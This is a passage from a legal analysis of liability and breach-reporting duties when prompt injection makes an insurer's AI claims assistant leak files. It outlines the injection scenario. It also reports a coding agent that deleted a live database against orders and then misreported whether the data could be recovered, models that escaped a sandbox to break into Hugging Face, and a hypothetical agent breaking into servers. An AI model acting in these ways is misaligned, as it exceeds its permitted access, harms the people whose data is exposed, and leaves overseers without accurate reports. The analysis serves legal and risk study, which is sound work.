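A report written this quickly will contain gaps, but the SolarWinds decision offers companies some reassurance about them. Paul, Weiss' *SDNY Court Deals Blow to SEC Cyber Enforcement* recounts that Judge Engelmayer found SolarWinds' first report, filed within days, had "appropriate gravity and detail" for such a short turnaround. He also refused to infer from two misclassified incidents that the company's whole reporting system was defective.

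In April 2026 five trade associations, including SIFMA (2026), which represents securities firms, asked the SEC to repeal or significantly narrow the four-day rule and a rule on annual cybersecurity disclosures. According to the legal blog Free Writings, they argued that the annual rule singles out one business risk for special treatment.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of digital products to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the exploitation, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix or other mitigation becomes available. They must also inform affected users. Most of the Act's other requirements start in December 2027.

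The duty falls on the integrator, because it sells the assistant under its own name, and not on the insurer, which only uses it. If the assistant runs purely as an online service, the Act probably doesn't apply, since it covers software supplied as a product and the remote processing the product needs.

The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. A claims assistant's mail tool that accepts any address clearly fits that definition, and the integrator can repair it. A model's general tendency to follow planted text seems to fit too, but it cannot be fully repaired. If every successful injection counts as a newly exploited vulnerability, an integrator with 300 customers could have to send early warnings every week. If the general weakness counts only once, regulators may not hear about new attacks that matter. No court has ruled on this, but the more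 sensible reading is that the integrator should report the particular route an attacker used, and that closing that route counts as mitigation.

### Blocked attacks and missing logs

If a filter stops the email about the leaking roof before the assistant reads it, the insurer has nothing to report under the GDPR or the state laws, because nobody obtained any data. The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't require a report either, because the attacker exploited nothing, but it allows voluntary reports of near misses. It is probably right not to require these reports, because reports of every blocked message would overwhelm the regulator.

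The insurer can still learn from a failed attack. If only a typo in the thief's address stopped a leak, the insurer might have no duty to tell anyone, but it would need to find out why the assistant followed the thief's instructions.

Poor logs can also force a company to notify more people than an attack affected. California's statute requires a company to notify people if it reasonably believes that an unauthorised person acquired their data, even without proof. An insurer that can't tell which files were stolen may have to write to all 200,000 customers when the thief took the files of only 40.

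To reconstruct an injection, the insurer needs the original email (including its faint text), the files the assistant opened, the messages it sent and the order of these events. Without the email, the insurer may be unable to tell whether the assistant was attacked or hallucinated. The GDPR requires a report in either case, but the integrator must report an exploited vulnerability only if there is reliable evidence of a malicious actor.

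An agent's own account of an incident is not enough, because it may be false. Secure Agentics reports that in July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted a company's live database while changes were prohibited. The agent then created a table of 4,000 fictional users and wrongly said the data could not be recovered.

This gives companies a perverse incentive not to keep records, because without them they may never become certain enough of a theft to trigger the disclosure deadline. The law counters this indirectly, through the GDPR's burden of proof, New York's record-keeping rule and the FTC's objections to poor logging. Any of these can lead to a penalty for the missing log, but only if someone discovers the theft another way, perhaps when the files appear for sale.

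### The gap in California's frontier AI law

Rules about personal data don't cover every serious incident involving an agent. Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most powerful AI models to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company had no duty to report the break-in, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. KQED describes the law as covering only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and as excluding safety evaluations like the one OpenAI was running.

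The exclusion may be narrower than that. The statute also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls, and exempts only evaluations designed to provoke that behaviour. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, which may not qualify. Even then, OpenAI might have had nothing to report, because the deception must also show a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

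A report to the state would not have informed the public. People learned of the break-in because Hugging Face announced it on 16 July. OpenAI acknowledged its models' role days later. Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own tests. KQED notes that only OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed failures to contain their models, but other developers may have had failures they haven't disclosed.

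The law would not apply to the home insurer, which develops no models. But under California's older breach statute, the insurer would have to notify a resident within 30 days if its assistant emailed her name and Social Security number to a thief, even if she were the only person affected.

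## How liability is divided among model provider, integrator and deployer

The home insurer has to tell its customers about the theft, so it is the company they are most likely to sue. It didn't train the model or write the mail tool, so if it has to pay, it will want the integrator and the model provider to cover part of the cost. Tort law and statutes determine what customers can claim from each company. The companies then divide the cost mostly according to contracts that the customers have never seen.

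### Who could have prevented the theft

In 2026 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) asked more than 20 members of the country's legal community who should be responsible for the harm AI agents cause. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) explains that the group began with what each company controls. The model developer chooses the training data, tests the model for safety and builds in guardrails. The company that builds the agent selects its tools and adds access controls and approval steps. Whoever uses the agent gives it instructions and can monitor what it does.

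The insurer's model provider could not have known that someone would connect its model to 200,000 files and an unrestricted mail tool. The integrator knew about the tool, and the insurer knew about the files. Some members of the group would expect a model developer to guard only against general risks, such as vulnerability to adversarial prompts, because it can't anticipate every use. Others replied that developers have the most control over their models and should do more before anyone else builds on them.

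Cost matters as well as control. Suppose, with invented figures, that limiting the assistant to the sender's own file costs $50,000 to program. If 300 insurers each did this, they would spend $15 million, whereas the integrator could build the limit into the product once for perhaps $500,000. That is a good reason to place much of the responsibility on the integrator, but a much weaker one if the assistant came with the limit switched on and the insurer switched it off.

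### What a customer can claim from each company

When several parties are to blame for a loss, a judge or jury assigns each a percentage of the fault, which American lawyers call comparative fault. The percentages matter most under several liability, where each defendant pays only its own share. Under joint and several liability, an injured customer can collect the full amount from any one responsible company. That company can then claim contribution, meaning reimbursement from the others for what it paid beyond its share. English law uses joint and several liability, and the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 requires courts to set a "just and equitable" share. Pennsylvania mostly uses several liability, but a defendant with at least 60 per cent of the fault may have to pay for the whole loss.

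In a prompt injection case, the victim's recovery depends heavily on whether the jury can blame the thief too. In *Couch v. Red Roof Inns* (2012), which concerned a motel guest attacked by an unknown criminal, Georgia's Supreme Court held that a jury could assign part of the fault to the attacker. Georgia also uses several liability, so each defendant owes only its own share. Suppose a customer there loses $10,000, and the jury assigns 50 per cent of the fault to the thief, 25 to the insurer, 20 to the integrator and 5 to the model provider. The thief's half will never be collected, so she can recover at most $5,000, and only by suing all three companies.

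The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* takes the opposite view and requires a company that failed to protect someone from a particular risk of deliberate wrongdoing to pay the wrongdoer's share as well as its own. This seems the better rule for injection, because the insurer should have guarded against the thief and should not owe less because the thief's conduct was worse.

Before liability is divided into percentages, the customer has to show that each company owed her a duty of care. That is harder against the integrator and the model provider, which may never have heard of her. The IMDA group discussed this problem using a hypothetical case. Alice tells a personal assistant agent to book a popular class that opens at midnight. The agent needs a document containing her details, but the cloud company that hosts it, Z, is down for maintenance. The agent breaks into Z's servers to get the document,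 exposing other people's documents, and some of those people become victims of identity theft.

IMDA reports general agreement that carelessness by any company in the chain could foreseeably harm Z and the others. But the group doubted that the agent's builder was legally close enough to them to owe them a duty, because it might then owe one to the whole world. The insurer's customers have a stronger argument than Z that they are owed a duty, because an integrator that sells a claims assistant knows it will handle policyholders' files. The retired teacher who paid a false release fee seems much closer to Z's position.

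### The model as a component

Under the American *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, the seller of a component is liable for harm from the finished product in only two situations. Either the component itself was defective, or the seller took a substantial part in integrating it into the product's design, and that integration made the product defective and caused the harm. If someone else builds an unsafe saw around a sound electric motor, the motor's maker is usually not liable.

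The model provider will argue that it supplied only a component, which can be used in a harmless assistant or a dangerous one, and that the integrator chose the dangerous design. A customer would reply that a model that obeys instructions planted in the text it reads is itself defective. To prove a design defect, she would usually have to point to a reasonable alternative design, and no model resists every such attack. She might still succeed if rival models sold at the same time and price resisted far more attacks. A provider whose model resists attacks about as well as its competitors' models has a much stronger defence.

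The provider loses some of this protection if its engineers helped the integrator choose the assistant's tools and permissions, which is common when a large customer adopts a new model. It loses all of it if it sells a finished agent, because it is then also the integrator. A statute can also apply to a vendor directly, as the Workday ruling shows for discrimination. In California, AB 316 prevents all three companies from using the agent's autonomy as a defense, but it doesn't set their shares of liability.

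### Product or service

Under strict product liability, the customer would not have to prove carelessness, but in the United States it applies only to products. Courts have traditionally not treated custom software and online services as products. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against the maker of a chatbot that a teenager had used before his suicide. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design rather than the ideas its characters expressed.

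That reasoning could help someone suing over the claims assistant, because its access to files and email addresses is part of its design. The type of harm is a bigger obstacle, since strict product liability generally covers injury to people and damage to property, and most of the insurer's customers have lost only money or privacy. The roofing company whose appointments the assistant deleted could at least argue that its records were property.

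The more an integrator tailors an assistant to one buyer, the more its work resembles a service, for which a claimant normally has to prove negligence. An off-the-shelf assistant sold to 300 insurers looks more like a product. Many agents are both, because the integrator sells a standard package and then spends two months configuring it.

### The new European rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive expressly makes software a product, including AI systems and software that runs on a supplier's servers. As IMDA notes, it covers AI systems placed on the EU market or put into service after 9 December 2026. An assistant installed in 2025 stays under the old rules, although a later change could bring it under the new ones if the change is substantial enough to make it a new product.

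The manufacturer is strictly liable for a defective product. The maker of a defective component is also liable if the manufacturer controlled the component's inclusion, so the model provider can't rely on the American component defence. When several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim full compensation from any one of them. No company can exclude or limit its liability to the victim by contract.

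The Directive also makes defects easier to prove. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that the product was probably defective. Both rules suit cases involving AI agents, whose failures are hard to reconstruct without the supplier's records.

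A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect, and that assessment includes cybersecurity. A criminal's involvement does not reduce the manufacturer's liability, and the preamble gives the example of an outsider exploiting a vulnerability. American negligence law is less clear on the argument that the thief was to blame. The claimant must still show that the assistant was defective, and one successful injection may not prove that.

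This helps the insurer's customers less than it seems to, because the Directive doesn't compensate a loss of privacy or a purely financial loss. It covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used solely for work, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. If a planted instruction made the assistant delete a customer's only copies of her family photographs, which she had uploaded to show water damage, she might have a claim. If it sent her bank details to a thief, she would have to claim under the GDPR instead. The roofing company can't claim under the Directive, because only natural persons can.

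The insurer is not normally the manufacturer. It could become one by putting its own name on the assistant, or by building its own.

### When a deployer takes on the provider's duties

The EU AI Act also allows responsibility to move along the chain. Under Article 25, a deployer or another company becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties, if it does any of the following:

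- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market, whatever its contract says about who performs the provider's duties;
- substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk;
- changes the purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

The home claims assistant is probably not high-risk. But suppose the insurer also sells life cover, and a manager who sees that the assistant reads medical letters well has it price applications. The insurer has now given the system a high-risk purpose, so it becomes the provider and the integrator ceases to be the provider of that system. The integrator must still cooperate and supply information, unless it had clearly specified that the system was not to be turned into a high-risk one.

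Some integrators address that exception in their contracts. In its AI terms, Intercom, whose Fin agent answers customer support questions for other businesses, forbids customers from changing a product's intended purpose in a way that could make it high-risk. The life insurance manager would therefore have broken the contract as well as taken on the provider's duties.

Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and technical access it needs to comply. An integrator could use this requirement to ask a model provider for injection test results. Like the Act's other rules for high-risk systems, these duties don't apply yet.

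### What the model providers promise

Companies in a supply chain can agree in advance who will bear a loss. A warranty is a promise about the product, a liability cap is the most one party will pay the other, and an indemnity is a promise to cover the other party's losses, usually from lawsuits by outsiders.

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the customer gets the model "as is", with no warranty that its outputs are accurate or free from error. The customer must evaluate whether outputs suit its purpose and decide where a person should review them. Apart from indemnities, neither party owes the other more than the fees paid in the previous twelve months. The cap covers negligence and applies even if the damage was foreseeable. The terms also exclude liability for indirect losses and lost data. For trial versions, Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* lower the limit to $1,000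 or the past year's fees, whichever is less.

Anthropic will defend a customer only against claims that the customer's authorised use of the service violated someone's intellectual property. The customer's indemnity to Anthropic is wider, covering third-party claims related to "Inputs or other data provided by Customer", and the cap doesn't apply to it. The integrator's software submitted the email about the leaking roof to the model, so if the insurer's customers sued Anthropic over that email, Anthropic could argue that the integrator had to defend the case and pay any judgment.

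That argument may fail. The indemnity excludes claims to the extent that they arise from Anthropic's own violation of law or breach of contract, and courts often require very clear wording before they make one company pay for another's negligence.

OpenAI gave customers slightly more in the May 2025 version of its business agreement. It warranted that its services would materially match their documentation and lifted the twelve-month cap for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. But customers had to indemnify OpenAI against claims related to their own applications. A claims assistant that an integrator builds on OpenAI's model is plainly such an application, so the wording covers an injection more clearly than Anthropic's does. A newer agreement took effect in January 2026. It keeps the cap, according to an automated summary by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents.

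OpenAI also has terms specifically for agents. Its *Service terms* (2026) make customers responsible for the actions that its "dots" and related agentic features take, and the content they share, on the customers' behalf. Customers must also set appropriate limits and provide oversight suited to the task. ConductAtlas dates the change to 30 September 2026. The clause covers OpenAI's own agentic features and may not apply to an assistant built by another company.

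Neither Anthropic's commercial terms nor OpenAI's service terms mention prompt injection. A customer could argue that an agent that sends files to a thief is not acting "on your behalf". OpenAI would answer that the customer chose the agent's access and failed to limit it. General wording tends to favour the provider, because a customer who wants protection against injection has to point to a promise that provides it, and these terms contain none.

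### What an integrator promises

The terms between the integrator and the insurer matter more, because that is the contract the insurer signed. Intercom's terms are one example, although an integrator selling to large insurers would probably negotiate. Intercom gives no warranty or indemnity for the output of its AI products. It also makes the customer responsible for everything submitted by its staff or by members of the public who use its service, "as if performed by Customer".

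Under a clause like that, the thief's email counts as the insurer's own. Intercom's *Terms of Service* (2025) also require the customer to indemnify Intercom against outsiders' claims relating to the customer's data, including data that members of the public supply. Intercom's separate guide for legal and security teams makes the customer responsible for testing Fin's training before it goes live.

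An integrator has a reasonable explanation for such terms, since it can't check what the public writes to each of its customers and usually has no say in which files a customer connects. The explanation is much weaker for the claims assistant, because the integrator wrote a mail tool that accepts any address, and the thief's words would have done little harm without that tool.

Courts don't always enforce these terms. In England, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 requires caps on liability for negligence to be reasonable, though it doesn't cover some international contracts. Courts in many American states won't enforce a cap on liability for gross negligence. That is one reason Clorox's surviving gross negligence claim against its help desk contractor is so valuable.

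A large insurer can also negotiate terms such as a separate, higher cap for data breaches, a promise that the assistant can open only the sender's file, and notice before the model changes. The promise about files is probably the most valuable because the integrator can keep it, unlike a promise to stop every injection, which it would eventually break. A small insurance broker usually has to take the standard terms. The IMDA group worried about that imbalance, and about a chain in which every company disclaims responsibility and the consumer bears the whole risk.

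The insurer's customers have not signed any of these contracts and are not bound by them, so the caps limit only what the companies can recover from one another.

### Controllers and processors

The GDPR requires the insurer, as controller, to have a written contract with any processor. The contract must require the processor to act only on the controller's documented instructions, keep the data secure, and get permission before passing it to another processor. If the integrator hosts the assistant, the model provider is normally its sub-processor, which is how Intercom describes the model companies it uses.

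A processor remains fully liable to the controller for its sub-processor's failures. The insurer can therefore hold the integrator liable if the model provider breaches its data protection duties, even though the insurer never dealt with the provider. The contract between the insurer and the integrator may cap that liability. Regulators can also act directly against processors such as the integrator, as one did when it fined the software supplier Advanced.

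Customers can sue a processor for compensation if it broke the GDPR duties that apply to processors or acted outside the controller's lawful instructions. After an injection, a customer could argue that the integrator's system acted outside the insurer's instructions, because the insurer never told anyone to send files to a thief. The integrator would reply that it ran the assistant exactly as the insurer had configured it. No clear authority settles the question, but the customer may not need this argument, because an unrestricted mail tool is probably a security failure in its own right.

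If both companies are responsible for the same damage, the customer can recover all of it from either. The one that pays can then recover the other's share.

### One theft under four sets of terms

Suppose the theft causes $10 million of recoverable harm in a state with joint and several liability. The thief has vanished. The customers sue the insurer, which pays the full amount and then seeks contribution. A court assigns 50 per cent of the blame to the insurer, 40 per cent to the integrator and 10 per cent to the model provider. The insurer paid the integrator $240,000 in fees over the previous year. All these figures are invented.

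| Contract terms | Insurer bears | Integrator bears | Model provider bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| No caps or indemnities | $5 million | $4 million | $1 million |
| Integrator's liability to the insurer capped at a year's fees; integrator indemnifies the model provider | $8.76 million | $1.24 million | Nothing |
| As above, and the insurer indemnifies the integrator for claims about its data | $10 million | Nothing | Nothing |
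| Cap raised to $5 million for data breaches; integrator indemnifies the model provider; insurer gives no indemnity | $5 million | $5 million | Nothing |

In the second row, the insurer has no contract with the model provider, so the provider's cap doesn't apply to the insurer's claim, and the insurer recovers $1 million from the provider. The provider passes that bill to the integrator under the indemnity. The integrator also owes the insurer $240,000, so it pays both amounts. In the third row, the integrator passes both amounts back to the insurer.

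The table assumes that courts enforce every clause as written and that the model provider owed the customers a duty. If the provider owed them no duty, the insurer can't claim contribution from it. But the figures show that standard terms can divide a loss very differently from how a court would divide the blame. A company with half the fault can end up with the whole loss, and the integrator may pay nothing, even though it could have fixed the mail tool for everyone.

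### When one integrator fails many customers

A right to recover losses from the integrator is worth only what the integrator can pay. Salesloft, a sales software company, owned Drift, an AI chat tool that businesses put on their websites and connected to their customer records. In August 2025, thieves used stolen access tokens for Drift to copy data from more than 700 organisations, mostly from their accounts with Salesforce, which hosts customer records. An investigation for Salesloft found that the intruders had access to its account on GitHub, a code-hosting site, between March and June.

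This theft is a useful warning about agents, even though it did not involve prompt injection. The customers had given one supplier standing access to their records, so the thieves gained access to all the customers' records at once.

The losses then spread further, because support records often contain passwords and keys that people have pasted into messages, and the thieves searched for them. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen data and replaced them. It told its customers that it was responsible for the tools it chose, and a court might reach a similar conclusion about the home insurer.

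From September 2025, people whose data had been stolen from Salesforce's customers sued Salesforce in federal court in California. Some also sued a company that had collected their data, such as the credit reporting firm TransUnion. The suits covered several thefts that year, including the one through Drift. Salesforce maintained that its own platform had not been compromised. Most of the victims had no dealings with Salesloft, so they looked for companies they knew or that could pay.

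If the claims assistant's integrator has 300 insurers as customers and each has a $4 million claim like the one in the table, the total is $1.2 billion, which few software firms could pay. Such an integrator has a commercial need to cap its liability, but a cap leaves each insurer with most of its own loss. A careful insurer would therefore ask about the integrator's finances and insurance, and limit the access it grants, before relying on any promise of reimbursement.

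### Proposals for a different division

*Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) uses economic analysis to ask which liability rules would most benefit society. Herbosch argues that agents largely resemble ordinary products and that tort law needs only targeted changes, whereas many scholars think AI is too opaque and unpredictable for existing law. The distinct problems arise mainly with highly complex systems and with systems whose benefits go largely to outsiders. In the second case, a company that pays for all of an agent's errors but collects only part of its benefits may use the agent too little.

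Herbosch also separates people who choose to rely on an agent, such as a driver who buys an autonomous car, from people who have one imposed on them, such as a hospital patient who doesn't know that AI is involved. Unlike the downstairs neighbour, the insurer chose the assistant and could bargain over its price and terms, so there is less reason to protect the insurer from a bad contract.

Herbosch compares causation in AI cases to causation in medical malpractice, where courts already deal with uncertainty about whether better treatment would have saved a patient. Some American courts compensate a patient for a lost chance of recovery. If the missing filter would have stopped one theft in five, that approach might give a customer a fifth of her loss, whereas the ordinary rule gives her nothing.

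Herbosch also proposes treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, for which the maker is normally strictly liable without any comparison with a better design. A customer could then argue that the model provider had trained its model on too few injection attempts, but it would be hard to decide how many are enough. A manufacturing defect is usually a departure from the maker's own plan, such as a crack in a bottle. Every copy of a model, however, has the same weakness, and more training would reduce it but not remove it.

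A majority of the IMDA group likewise thought that existing common law could handle many cases. Members were more divided about proof. Some thought courts could manage it, while others thought that tracing a fault through training data, system design and a user's instructions was exceptionally difficult. They also considered the possibility that Alice's agent might have caused its harm even though everyone in the chain had taken reasonable care.

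The group discussed strict liability for such cases. One version would let the victim claim from any of a defined set of companies, with one of them paying first and later recovering shares from the rest. Supporters argued that this would spare victims a technical dispute they could never afford. Opponents feared open-ended liability and thought the rule would treat a company that invested in safeguards no better than one that didn't. Possible compromises included capping the amount, limiting the rule to high-risk uses or consumer cases, and covering only people within one or two steps of the agent.

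Having the deployer pay first would suit prompt injection cases. If a well-restricted assistant sent one customer's file to a thief, the customer would be compensated, even though they have no negligence claim because nobody was careless. The objection about safeguards is weaker here because an insurer that restricts its assistant would pay for one file instead of 200,000.

Two bills introduced in the US Senate in 2025 would change AI developers' liability in opposite ways. The AI LEAD Act, proposed by Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley in September, would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers under federal law for defective design or inadequate warnings. A deployer would mainly be liable if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. The bill would also restrict developers' use of contract terms to avoid liability. Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced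 in June, would protect developers from many lawsuits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems, provided the developers publish specified information about their models.

In the case of the claims assistant, the AI LEAD Act would encourage customers to seek compensation from the companies that built the product rather than from the insurer. But it could hold the insurer less responsible than it should, because connecting an assistant to every customer file may be neither a modification nor a deliberate misuse, even though that decision made the theft so large. The RISE Act assumes that an informed professional can judge a tool's output, which fits a lawyer reading a draft better than an assistant that sends messages overnight.

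### Who insures the insurer

Each of the three companies may have bought liability insurance, including the home insurer, which is then an ordinary policyholder. Older policies often do not mention AI, which leaves the parties to argue after a loss about whether AI-related claims are covered. Some insurers have begun to exclude them explicitly. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for much of the American market, published optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies, available from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a far broader exclusion for policies covering professional errors and directors' decisions. It applies to claims arising from any actual or alleged use of AI.

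An exclusion that broad could remove cover for the claims assistant even if the real mistake was giving it an unrestricted mail tool. A cyber policy is more likely to pay, because these policies ordinarily cover stolen data. But some require "unauthorised access" to a computer system, and the assistant was authorised to open every file, so the home insurer would want wording that covers theft by manipulating an authorised program. In 2024 the cyber insurer Coalition added an endorsement that expressly includes security failures caused by AI.

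Insurance policies often set a much lower limit for fraud that persuades someone to send money voluntarily than for hacking. If a prompt injection makes the assistant pay a thief, the parties may dispute whether the loss came from hacking, with a $10 million limit, or deception, with a limit of perhaps $250,000.

Specialist AI insurance is also appearing. Armilla, a Canadian company, began selling a policy through Lloyd's of London in 2025 that can pay when an AI tool performs worse than it did when Armilla assessed it. The policy is better suited to a model that gets worse after an update than to one that was already easy to manipulate when assessed. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, links insurance to a standard called AIUC-1, which requires audits and repeated adversarial tests.

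An underwriter assessing the claims assistant would ask much the same questions as a court: which files the assistant can open, who approves unusual messages, how often someone tests it, and what the integrator has promised to pay. The underwriter would also ask how many other policyholders use the same integrator, because a single attack could lead to claims from all of them.

A company's answers on a cyber insurance application have to be true. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a cyber policy after a ransomware attack on International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer. The company had stated that it protected its systems with multi-factor authentication, but Travelers alleged that it protected only the firewall that way. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy as if it had never existed. A home insurer that states on its application that an employee approves every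 message to a new address, and later switches off the approvals to clear a backlog, should tell its underwriter before the policy renews.
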